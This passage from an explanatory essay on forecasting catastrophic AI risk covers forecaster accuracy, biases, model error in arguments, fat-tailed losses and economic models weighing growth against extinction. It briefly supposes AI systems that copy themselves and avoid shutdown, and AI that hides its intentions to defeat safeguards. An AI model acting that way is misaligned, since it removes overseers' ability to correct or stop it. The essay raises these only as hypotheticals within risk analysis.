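| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. One wrong idea about how fast language models would improve could have caused all four mistakes, so they are not independent. But other forecasters made the same mistake. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, commissioned forecasts from the platform Hypermind, and in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) he writes that actual performance was far out in the tail of what the forecasters had thought possible. He says he and other experts he talked to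 also underestimated progress. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, machine-learning researchers did better in the second year of his experiment, while the superforecasters kept underestimating progress.

More recent forecasts have a mixed record. The next table includes two measures of climate technology from the 2022 tournament for comparison.

| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
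|---|---|---|
| MMLU, June 2022 | 57% | 68% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems, 2026 | 14% | At least 33% |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $4.50 a kilogram (superforecasters), $3.50 (experts) | $7.50 |
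| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes (superforecasters), 0.60 million (experts) | 0.01 million |

The LiveCodeBench result comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026). The median expert, surveyed in November and December 2025, did not expect a score of 33% until the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached it soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded that the median expert seemed to be "substantially underestimating" progress. A reader pointed out that the test set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Each of the four leading models had previously solved one, but between them they had solved three different problems, so the advance in what AI could do was smaller than the rise from one problem to five.

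The FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right, as Epoch AI noted, but some forecasters had the advantage of answering after OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* shows that, by the end of 2024, o3 had already beaten the median end-of-2025 forecast of those who answered before the announcement.

The climate results make the experts' better record on AI less impressive. Experts expected faster change than superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or extending the current trend, partly because many of the questions were about rare events or slow trends. The median of everyone's forecasts was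 much more accurate than individual forecasts, but not clearly more accurate than extending the trend.

### From faster progress to greater danger

If forecasters underestimated what AI would be able to do, they may also have underestimated the chance that it would cause a catastrophe. One direct test of part of this idea is whether the tournament's most accurate short-term forecasters were more worried about the long term. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between short-term accuracy and views of long-term risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. But the test could easily have missed a real connection, because most of the 38 questions were not about AI, and people who disagreed about extinction often agreed about the next few years.

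The institute's 2023 experiment with sceptics and concerned experts offers better evidence of why the inference is weak. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger says that the sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass people in at least 95% of economically important fields by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. Yet the sceptics' final estimate of an existential catastrophe was only 0.12%. Even if all of that risk depended on such powerful AI, learning that it was certain to arrive would raise their estimate to just 0.13%, so their optimism came from what they expected to happen after it arrived.

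A surprise about a dangerous ability would have changed the sceptics' minds far more than one about mathematics problems. They gave only about a 1% chance to the crux mentioned earlier, that evaluators would find AI systems able to copy themselves and avoid shutdown. If that happened, they would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%.

The risk of a catastrophe also depends on how fast AI progresses. In the earlier illustration based on the institute's 2026 panel, doubling the chance of rapid progress raised that risk by only half. If forecasters have underestimated the chance of rapid progress, that would justify raising the estimated risk by about half, but not tenfold.

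Even that adjustment assumes that better test scores mean greater effects on the world. A researcher at Open Philanthropy, giving personal conclusions that no one else had thoroughly vetted, found that past forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, publication-based measures and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. In Steinhardt's first round, AI's resistance to being fooled by deliberately altered images also improved somewhat more slowly than forecasters had expected. AI that passes exams but is easily fooled might be too unreliable to take over anything, or it might cause more accidents.

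More of the forecasts can be checked in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute asked participants whether Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Biases in both directions

Forecasters could misjudge the probability of catastrophe for reasons that have little to do with AI. Narayanan and Kapoor concentrate on biases that raise estimates, while titotal describes some that raise them and some that lower them. The evidence for most of these biases comes from fields other than AI.

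| Possible bias | Effect on the estimate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Worried people are more likely to study AI risk or take up forecasting | Raises it | 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement much concerned with AI risk, against 9% of superforecasters |
| A high estimate shows commitment to a community | Raises it | Narayanan and Kapoor's impression of the AI safety community |
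| People who know little think a very low number would be overconfident | Raises it | An invented example, in which someone gives the Yellowstone supervolcano a 5% chance of a huge eruption within 50 years, when the scientific estimate is about 0.007% |
| People overrate dangers that are easy to picture | Raises it | Psychological research on how people judge risk |
| People expect the future to resemble the present | Lowers it | People often ignore warnings of natural disasters |
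| People avoid distressing information | Lowers it | Psychological research, with no test on AI forecasts |
| Forecasters multiply too many uncertain steps | Lowers it | Nate Silver's 2% for Donald Trump's nomination |
| People stay close to the first number they see | Either | After seeing a high number on a roulette wheel, people gave higher guesses for how many African countries belong to the UN |
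| People copy respected forecasters | Either | A plausible account of how a community settles on a figure such as 5% |

The list of upward biases is longer, but that is little evidence about which side is stronger, since nobody has measured the size of most of the biases. The most direct evidence is about who took part in the tournament. It includes the difference in meetup attendance and a difference in dropout rates. A commenter on the tournament's announcement noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suggested that those who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. Both differences are good reasons to doubt that the experts' median represents their fields. They are weaker reasons to think it is too high, because some worried experts, like some of the safety leaders, may have studied the arguments more carefully.

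## Can a focus on likely outcomes understate catastrophic risk?

Biases can push an estimate of the probability of catastrophe up or down, but even a correct estimate can mislead people. Critics who say that a focus on likely outcomes understates the danger may mean that forecasters set the probability too low, that people accept a low probability but then act as if it were zero, or that people remember the probability but forget how much there is to lose.

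A ferry company could make any of these mistakes. It could believe that its ferry sinks on one trip in 100,000 when the true figure is one in 1,000. It could know the true figure but carry no lifeboats because the ferry nearly always arrives. Or it could buy enough insurance to replace the ferry without counting the passengers' deaths as part of the loss. Better statistics would correct only the first mistake.

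### When the argument itself may be wrong

A probability usually depends on an argument, and the argument may contain a mistake. Suppose a report concludes that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a million. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance of a catastrophe if the report's reasoning is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

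P(*X*) = P(*X* if *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* if not *A*) × P(not *A*)

To see how much the second part can matter, suppose there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 5% risk of catastrophe if it is. Out of a million equally convincing arguments, 990,000 would be sound, and about one catastrophe would occur among those cases. The other 10,000 would be flawed, and about 500 catastrophes would occur among them. The total is about 501 in a million, or one in 2,000, about 500 times the report's figure.

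Ord and his co-authors use more cautious numbers. They start from a report that gives a risk of one in a billion, then assume a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is flawed and a one-in-a-thousand risk if it is. The total risk still rises about a thousandfold, to just over one in a million.

A one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is flawed seems too low. By one estimate, journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Mistakes also happen when the stakes are high. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

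Physicists also made a mistake when they argued, before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, that it was safe. They relied partly on the fact that natural collisions of the same kind had never destroyed the Earth or the Moon. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in this argument: nobody would be around to observe it if their planet had been destroyed. Their corrected calculation still supported the conclusion that the collider was safe, putting the risk below one in a trillion a year, lower than the original limit of two in a billion.

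When an argument puts the probability of a disaster extremely low, almost all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the argument is mistaken. *Probing the Improbable* appeared shortly before the Large Hadron Collider started work. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote an analysis of the collider's safety, spoke of a chance of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to support a probability that low.

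The main weakness of the method is that the argument under suspicion does not supply the 5%. The answer depends almost entirely on it.

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Total risk, with a 1% chance of a flaw |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 200 |
| 5% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

Ord and colleagues accept that the probability of catastrophe if a reassuring argument is wrong is generally the hardest number to estimate. They also consider the objection that their method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. They answer that there is no plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so. People have described plausible ways for AI to destroy the world. But estimating how dangerous AI would be if the reassuring arguments failed requires returning to the arguments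 for danger, which the two sides already disagreed about.

The correction also changes the estimates people give for AI much less than it changes an estimate of one in a million. Suppose each of the following estimates has a 10% chance of being based on a mistake, and the risk is 5% if it is.

| Original estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|
| 0.12% (the sceptics in the 2023 experiment) | 0.6% |
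| 5% (the median AI researcher in 2023) | 5% |
| 99% (someone almost certain of doom) | 90% |

The sceptics' estimate becomes five times as high, the researchers' does not change, and the pessimist's falls. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that doubt lowers very high estimates and raises very low ones. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) applies this to the argument that superintelligent AI threatens humanity. It finds that the argument would fail under one demanding set of assumptions about objective morality. Those assumptions might be true, so the risk is lower than the argument alone implies, but still above zero.

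The correction is meant for calculated probabilities, whereas a forecaster who says 0.12% after weeks of discussion may already have allowed for being wrong. Adding another allowance would then count the same doubt twice. Nobody can tell from the number alone how much the forecaster allowed for error.

A second, independent argument for the same conclusion reduces the chance of error. The analysis of the Large Hadron Collider used three arguments that any black holes it made would not be dangerous. Black holes should evaporate at once. If they do not, they should keep their electric charge, and charged ones made by cosmic rays would already have done visible damage. If both of those arguments fail, the survival of very dense stars shows that any dangerous black hole would grow too slowly to matter.

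The case for an Intermediate outcome also has four parts: slow adoption, bottlenecks, opposed interests and correction after warnings. They are not independent, because an AI that could do its own research, run its own factories and hide its intentions would defeat all four. If each part was enough by itself to prevent catastrophe and had a 10% chance of failing, catastrophe would require all four to fail. That would happen only once in 10,000 cases if they were independent, but because they are not, the chance could be close to 10%.

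### Dangers nobody has listed

A sound argument can also understate the probability of catastrophe if it covers only familiar dangers. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) call the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem". They sort catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has imagined yet. Regulators of a new drug mostly know what could go wrong and have to find out how often it does, but for the most advanced AI they lack a full list of events to assign probabilities to.

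Carpenter and colleagues want one team to write detailed scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters to estimate the probability and cost of each. The United States already does something similar for terrorism. In 2024 the government asked large insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, with wind blowing north-east at 5 to 10 miles per hour. Such detail can also show that a frightening scenario is implausible, so the procedure could lower estimates as well as raise them.

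More data from ordinary incidents will not necessarily improve estimates of catastrophic risk. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) considers attacks on systems that many financial firms depend on. In its model, criminals who want money attack the edges, where attacks are cheaper, while an attacker who wants to cause harm attacks the centre. Most recorded attacks are by criminals, so even a very long record would understate the risk of collapse. Records of small accidents caused by AI agents could likewise understate the risk of a large one if it would have a different cause.

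### Uncertainty taken for safety

In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander uses the name "safe uncertainty fallacy" for the argument that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. The conclusion does not follow, because complete uncertainty is no more a reason to expect safety than disaster.

Alexander was criticizing the economist Tyler Cowen. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) argues that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would bring when they were new. He thinks we should respond to predictions of existential risk with "radical agnosticism", the view that "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely". He calls existential risk from AI a distant possibility, like every other future one might imagine, and says that "we should take the plunge".

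Alexander tried to work out what argument could lead there, and rejected three candidates. The first is that inventions have hardly ever threatened humanity, so the base rate is low. He replies that one could equally count the dozen or so times that a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor, which gives a base rate near 100%. (Those species evolved rather than being invented, so this comparison has its own problems.) The second is that extinction is only one of perhaps 100 possible futures, so it has a 1% chance. He imagines a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching the Earth. The aliens might be traders, missionaries, scientists or long dead, but listing more harmless reasons for the visit wouldn't make the ship any safer. The third is that one may assume a danger is zero until someone proves otherwise. He recalls that early in 2020, doctors who found no study of whether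 the new coronavirus spread between people told the public that there was no evidence it did.

Cowen's remark about specific scenarios is true, but it does not show that extinction is unlikely. Suppose there are 100 detailed futures, each with a 1% chance, and 20 of them end in extinction. Each one is very unlikely, but the chance of extinction is 20%. Detailed scenarios in which humanity muddles through are just as unlikely as detailed scenarios of extinction.

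Still, Alexander's summary is unfair to Cowen, who doesn't claim that all will be well. Cowen expects many bad disruptions, supports alignment research and has helped to fund it. He favors going ahead with AI because he thinks the unusually calm period that most living Americans have known is ending anyway, so there is no "ongoing stasis" to choose, and because he thinks holding back would give up AI's benefits, including its help against other existential risks. He also doubts that rival countries would agree to stop. If he is right, both choices have uncertain outcomes, and it is a mistake to count the dangers of only one. The starship is a poor comparison because nobody has to decide whether to build it.

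Cowen also reasonably warns that destruction is easier to describe than a functioning society, so someone who thinks about the future from scratch may become more pessimistic simply by continuing to think. That is a reason to distrust a vivid story, but it doesn't justify any particular probability.

His agnosticism is also incomplete. He predicts that the good from the new technology will considerably outweigh the bad, which is a forecast of the same longer-term effects he says no one can predict. A consistent agnostic would have to doubt the benefits too. Two months later, he argued that the worriers needed to make a more convincing case and were too willing to empower the state to reduce an uncertain risk, according to the episode description he reproduced in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023). Much like Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, this one is about who has to justify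 a restriction, and it can be right even if the risk is high.

Alexander's own rule for ignorance does not work well either. He says that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% probability, even if it is nonsense such as "bloxors are greeblic". But someone totally uncertain about AI can't give 50% each to extinction, utopia and an ordinary future, because the total would be 150%. The answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities, the same problem he found in the argument about 100 futures, so his estimate of 33% has to rest on other reasons.

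### How people treat small probabilities

People can also know that a risk is above zero and still act as if it were zero. In *Rock is Strong*, thezvi discusses one of Alexander's examples, a security guard in a building that robbers break into once every decade or two. The noises he hears always turn out to be the wind, so he stops checking. If he hears one noise a night and a robber comes once in 15 years, "it's the wind" is correct 99.98% of the time, but it is useless because the company pays him for the one night it is wrong. A forecaster who always predicted an ordinary future would have an equally good record until the exception came.

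Psychologists have found that people can give small probabilities too much weight or too little. In the 1970s Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between a sure gain of 5 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of gaining 5,000. Most took the gamble. When the choice was between a sure loss of 5 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 5,000, most preferred the sure loss. In each case the two options are worth the same on average, so people seemed to give the small probability too much weight. This helps to explain why people buy both lottery tickets and insurance. But Kahneman and Tversky also noted that people sometimes ignore very unlikely events.

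Later experiments suggest that how people learn about a risk affects how they respond to it. When participants learned the odds by trying a gamble repeatedly instead of reading them, they tended to choose as if rare outcomes were less likely than they were, partly because many never saw the rare outcome. An event with a 1% chance of occurring on each try has about a 60% chance of not occurring in 50 tries.

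People read descriptions of extinction from AI, which may lead them to overweight a small probability, but they also use chatbots every day without a catastrophe, which may lead them to underweight it. Experiments with small sums of money cannot show which effect is stronger when human survival is at stake, but they suggest that an AI researcher who writes about takeover all day and an office worker who uses AI to draft emails could react very differently to the same 5% probability of catastrophe.

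Forecasters rarely put the risk of extinction from AI at exactly zero; only seven forecasts in the 2022 tournament did. Planners are more likely to round the risk down to zero later, when they take the median forecast as the future and prepare for nothing else. They have to ignore some risks, because nobody can plan for everything, but they need a reason for where they set the cutoff. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) gives a simple test, using the example of officials who decide how far from a fault line people may build. The officials start by considering only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance each year, then repeat the analysis for 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. They were right to ignore the rarer earthquakes if the safe distance stays near 100 metres, but not if it keeps growing.

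### Fat tails and the dismal theorem

Nordhaus devised this test in reply to the economist Martin Weitzman, who thought that for climate change the answer might keep growing forever. They disagreed about the size of the loss, which depends on how quickly disasters become rarer as they get worse. The table compares two invented cases. In both, a disaster of size 1 has a 10% chance, and the disaster in each row is ten times as bad as the one before. It is also 100 times as rare in the thin-tailed case, but only five times as rare in the fat-tailed case.

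| Size of disaster | Chance, thin tail | Expected loss | Chance, fat tail | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 2% | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.001% | 0.001 | 0.4% | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.00001% | 0.0001 | 0.08% | 0.8 |

With a thin tail, the first row accounts for 90% of the expected loss, and an analyst could ignore the others. With a fat tail, each row adds twice as much as the one before. The four rows add up to 1.5 and ten rows would add up to about 102. The total grows without limit as rows are added, so the most likely disaster is almost useless for estimating the expected loss.

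Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argues that ignorance itself should raise the probability we assign to extreme outcomes. If a quantity follows a bell curve with a known average and standard deviation, a value more than five standard deviations from the average occurs about once in 1.7 million times. If we have to estimate both from just four measurements, the next measurement will be more than five estimated standard deviations from the estimated average about once in 48 times, because the four may happen to lie close together and make the standard deviation look too small. Extreme events are rare by definition, so past observations provide the least evidence about them.

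Weitzman combines this with a common assumption about welfare, that losing a given amount hurts people more the poorer they already are. As consumption approaches zero, the harm grows without limit. If the tail is fat enough, the harm grows faster than the probability falls, and the expected loss is infinite. This is his "dismal theorem". To get a usable answer, an analyst has to put a limit on how bad the end of civilisation would be, and the answer depends heavily on that limit.

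Weitzman guessed that if governments acted only gradually on climate change, there was about a 5% chance of warming above 10°C within two centuries or so, and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures "unbelievably crude" and did not claim to know how much more cautious people should be. But he objected to analysts who treat small, imprecise probabilities as zero, and thought that anyone who looks only at the middle of the distribution should have to explain why the tail does not matter.

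Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only under two strong assumptions, that the tail is very fat and that the harm has no limit. The second would absurdly require society to spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid with a one in 10²⁰ chance of ending all consumption, and to do so even if the chance were far smaller. He considered it more realistic to treat the end of consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

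Nordhaus also tested whether economic disasters have a fat enough tail for the theorem to apply. In his simplified model, it applies if risk aversion, a measure of how strongly people dislike risk, is at least *k* + 1, where *k* is a number that is smaller when the tail is fatter. He looked at falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and estimated *k* at about 4.2 for falls of more than 15% and about 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. Taking *k* as 3, he concluded that risk aversion would have to be at least 4, which is more than economists normally observe.

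This is weaker evidence about human extinction than about recessions, because no record of past disasters can include one that left nobody alive to recover. The largest fall in Nordhaus's data was 89% in Liberia, where the war ended and other countries could still trade with it and send aid.

Nordhaus also points out in his reply that the dismal theorem does not compare policies, a point that applies directly to AI. A possible catastrophe, however terrible, should affect the choice between policies only if people can change its probability.

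Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, replied that his ideas did not depend on the particular mathematics he used. He argued that if a small change in the assumed harm from extreme heat can transform the recommended policy, then ordinary calculations, including Nordhaus's, are unreliable too. The two agreed on more than this argument suggests. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, called tail events important and found no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies.

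### What this means for AI

Both economists mentioned AI in passing. Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen possible catastrophes, though he thought climate change more worrying, and Nordhaus mentioned "robotic enslavement". More recently, Andrew Leigh, an Australian politician and economist, connected the theorem to extinction from AI in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026). He said that calculations of how much to spend on preventing extinction support a similar conclusion to the theorem's but do not rely on the theorem.

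Extinction is a single outcome, so its expected loss is its probability multiplied by its badness, whatever the shape of the tail. If a disaster that would kill eight billion people has a 1% chance, the expected number of deaths is 80 million, which is enormous even without Weitzman's theorem about infinite expected losses. A forecaster who reports only a median can leave out this loss even if the tail is thin. Lasting misery might be worse than extinction, and Weitzman's problem would be more serious there because the badness has no obvious limit.

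Fat tails are more relevant to smaller AI disasters, which can come in any size. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that incidents seem to be getting rarer for a given amount of AI use, but that the largest possible loss from one incident seems to be growing. If that continues and people do little to control the worst risks, a few severe events could account for most of the expected loss. Selling more policies normally makes insurers safer, but not when one loss can exceed all their others combined.

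There is little direct evidence that losses from AI have a fat tail. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, analyses how sudden jumps in an AI system's behaviour could produce one. But Perrier notes that data are scarce and warns that the distribution of a system's internal parameters does not reveal the distribution of catastrophes.

### Does the same reasoning favour utopia?

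Model error applies to good outcomes as well. If someone argues that a Heaven outcome has a one-in-a-million chance, the argument may be flawed and the true chance much higher. Someone agnostic about the future has no more reason to round Heaven down to zero than Hell. If doubt raises both, the extra probability must come from the Intermediate outcomes. The effect is probably small, because few researchers start with such a low estimate. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the mean probability given to "extremely good" outcomes was 23%.

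Weitzman's argument differs because it assumes that a loss of consumption affects welfare more than an equal gain. In one common version, the welfare of a person with consumption *c* is −1/*c*. Someone with a consumption of 1 has a welfare of −1. Unlimited wealth would raise this to 0, while losing half their consumption would lower it to −2. Losing half their consumption would therefore harm them as much as unlimited wealth would benefit them, so a small chance of ruin can matter much more than an equally small chance of Heaven.

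That result depends on the assumption that value levels off as people get richer. On Moorhouse and MacAskill's linear view, the value of the whole future does not level off, because each additional galaxy of happy people adds as much as the last. A tiny chance of a near-best future could then dominate the calculation, just as a tiny chance of catastrophe can. Extinction also becomes much worse on this view, because it destroys the chance of such a future. Anyone who argues for caution from the size of an extreme outcome therefore has to explain why an extremely good outcome is not an equally strong argument for speed. One possible answer is that Heaven can usually be reached later, while extinction is permanent, but this fails if the delay itself carries a serious risk.

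### Which charges hold?

Many AI researchers who expect an Intermediate outcome avoid all three mistakes. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher gave extinction or similarly severe disempowerment a 10% chance, up from 5% in the 2023 survey. Both figures are far too high for model error to change them much or for anyone to mistake them for zero, and the survey question specified the loss. These researchers may be wrong about the probability, but focusing on Intermediate outcomes did not make them overlook catastrophic ones.

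Narayanan and Kapoor are more open to this objection because they describe a median future and attach no probability to the alternatives. Suppose someone is 90% confident that AI is a normal technology, and puts the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.1% if it is and 10% if it is not. The total risk is about 1.1%, and over 90% of it comes from the case in which the thesis is wrong. These numbers are invented, but similar ones give much the same result. An accurate description of the most likely world can therefore leave out most of the risk, and more evidence for slow adoption would reduce the total only if it also made the alternative less likely or less deadly.

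Narayanan and Kapoor want society to prepare for attacks and accidents, so they do not treat the danger as zero. Their advice that governments should ignore probabilities of extinction is riskier. It does little harm if governments take other precautions anyway, but a government that drops the estimates and then does nothing is in practice treating the risk as zero. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that rough and contested probabilities are unavoidable in managing risk, since doing nothing is also a choice.

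The criticism that forecasts leave out catastrophic losses applies mainly to people who use economic forecasts to summarize what AI will bring. Someone who reads only that growth will be 3.5% a year in the late 2040s learns nothing about the futures in which the economy no longer exists.

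## How should an unlikely extreme count in a decision?

People can agree that AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone and still disagree about what governments should do. One might multiply the 1% by the number of lives at stake and spend whatever the result justifies. Another might distrust calculations in which a small chance of an enormous loss outweighs everything else, and support only measures that would be useful anyway. A third might set the probability aside and ask whether current plans would still work if the worst happened.

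### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones uses expected value to ask how much risk of extinction faster growth could justify. In his simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of human extinction. People can stop whenever they like and keep what they have gained. Jones invented the 1% to show how the trade-off works.

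Another year of AI is worthwhile if the growth is worth more than the lives it puts at risk. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, around six times what the average person consumes in a year. If another year of AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of losing a year of life, the risk is as bad as losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the gain. But as people get richer, an extra dollar matters less and they will give up more consumption to protect their lives. Once a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption, the expected loss equals the gain and another year of AI is no longer worthwhile.

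How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly extra income becomes less valuable, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if γ is 3, a quarter as much.

| γ | Best time to stop | Consumption by then | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
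| 1 | After 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | After 4.5 years | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | After 2.4 years | 1.27 times | 2% |

Two people who agree completely about AI could therefore accept very different risks, one 33% and the other 2%, because they value wealth differently. The result is just as sensitive to the annual risk. If that risk were 2%, the first year's danger would be equivalent to losing 12% of consumption, which is more than the 10% gain, so people should never start, whatever the value of γ.

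In a second model, people choose once whether to use AI and risk extinction. The table gives the highest risk worth taking for each of three prizes if they survive: growth rises from 2% to 10% a year, consumption becomes unlimited at once, or growth rises and the death rate also halves.

| γ | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
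| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies little extra risk, because welfare has a ceiling and people in rich countries are already fairly close to it. Longer lives justify much more. In the model, halving the death rate raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and those extra years can be compared directly with the years lost to extinction. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% and γ at 2 should refuse AI that only makes people rich, but accept AI that also doubles their lifespans. Amodei's hope that people will live to 150 is therefore a better argument for taking the risk than his hope of 20% growth in poor countries, at least for people who are already rich. Extra income is worth more to the very poor, so it justifies more risk for them.

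Concern for future generations makes the calculation more cautious if AI brings only wealth, because extinction would eliminate those generations too. But if AI also lengthens lives, future people would share that benefit. In Jones's example, a utilitarian who cares equally about every generation would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction to double everyone's lifespan, because a 50% chance of twice as much life leaves the expected amount of life unchanged.

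Many people will take that as a reason to doubt the method. Jones acknowledges that his models treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and that people who think extinction is worse would accept less risk. The models also leave out the option of waiting until AI is safer. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, an extension on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds the option to pause. After a coding error was corrected in August 2025, pausing turned out to be the best choice in some cases.

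### What it is worth to remove a 1% risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that people will develop AI anyway and asks how much they should pay to make it safer. He starts from the value US government agencies place on a statistical life, about $10 million. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average.

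At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 per person. This is more than the average American's share of a year's GDP, about $85,000. If the danger is 10 to 20 years away, people could spread the cost and pay roughly 5–10% of their income each year. This calculation excludes people not yet born. Jones notes that Americans gave up about 4% of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was around 0.3%, though he doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

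But $100,000 is the price of removing the whole risk, and spending might remove only part of it. In Jones's main case, the catastrophe would come in ten years, half of the 1% risk cannot be removed, and spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the rest. He concludes that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The table shows how the result changes when he varies one assumption at a time.

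| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Catastrophe would come in 20 years | 10.2% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% |

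He also ran ten million simulations with randomly drawn assumptions. The optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, where the risk was low or money did little to reduce it.

These results, from a March 2025 draft, look far too high given the paper's own figures. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 a person, but it reduces risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model seems to include the benefit of ten years of spending but only one year of lost consumption. If it included all ten years of lost consumption, the best spending in the main case would be zero, because even the first dollar would cost more than the resulting risk reduction is worth.

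The basic calculation is still sound. Lowering every American's risk of death by a thousandth of a percentage point saves 3,400 lives on average, worth $34 billion, or about 0.12% of US GDP. A measure that achieves this for less than that is a good buy, but Jones's main case assumes that no such measures exist. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* asked the most important question about the paper: how much does each dollar reduce the risk? The commenter also feared that spending $100 billion a year could backfire, since many people who work on AI risk already accuse one another of making it worse.

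Governments don't pay these prices to reduce other extinction risks. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, accepts that society should invest significantly in reducing the danger from AI, but compares Jones's figures with what the United States spends on asteroid defence. She roughly estimates that about $3 billion of spending reduced the chance of a devastating impact over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. This saves about 4,000 American lives on average, at $750,000 each, which is a tenth of the $7.5 million at which Jones values a life ten years from now.

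Chevalier offers several explanations. People may consider extinction less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or find very small probabilities hard to judge. Countries can also leave the work to others, because whoever deflects an asteroid protects everyone. She expects this problem to be worse for AI, where a country that slows down for safety gives its rivals a reason to speed up. The asteroid budget is good evidence of how governments will act, but it gives little reason to think they are acting wisely.

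### Pascal's wager

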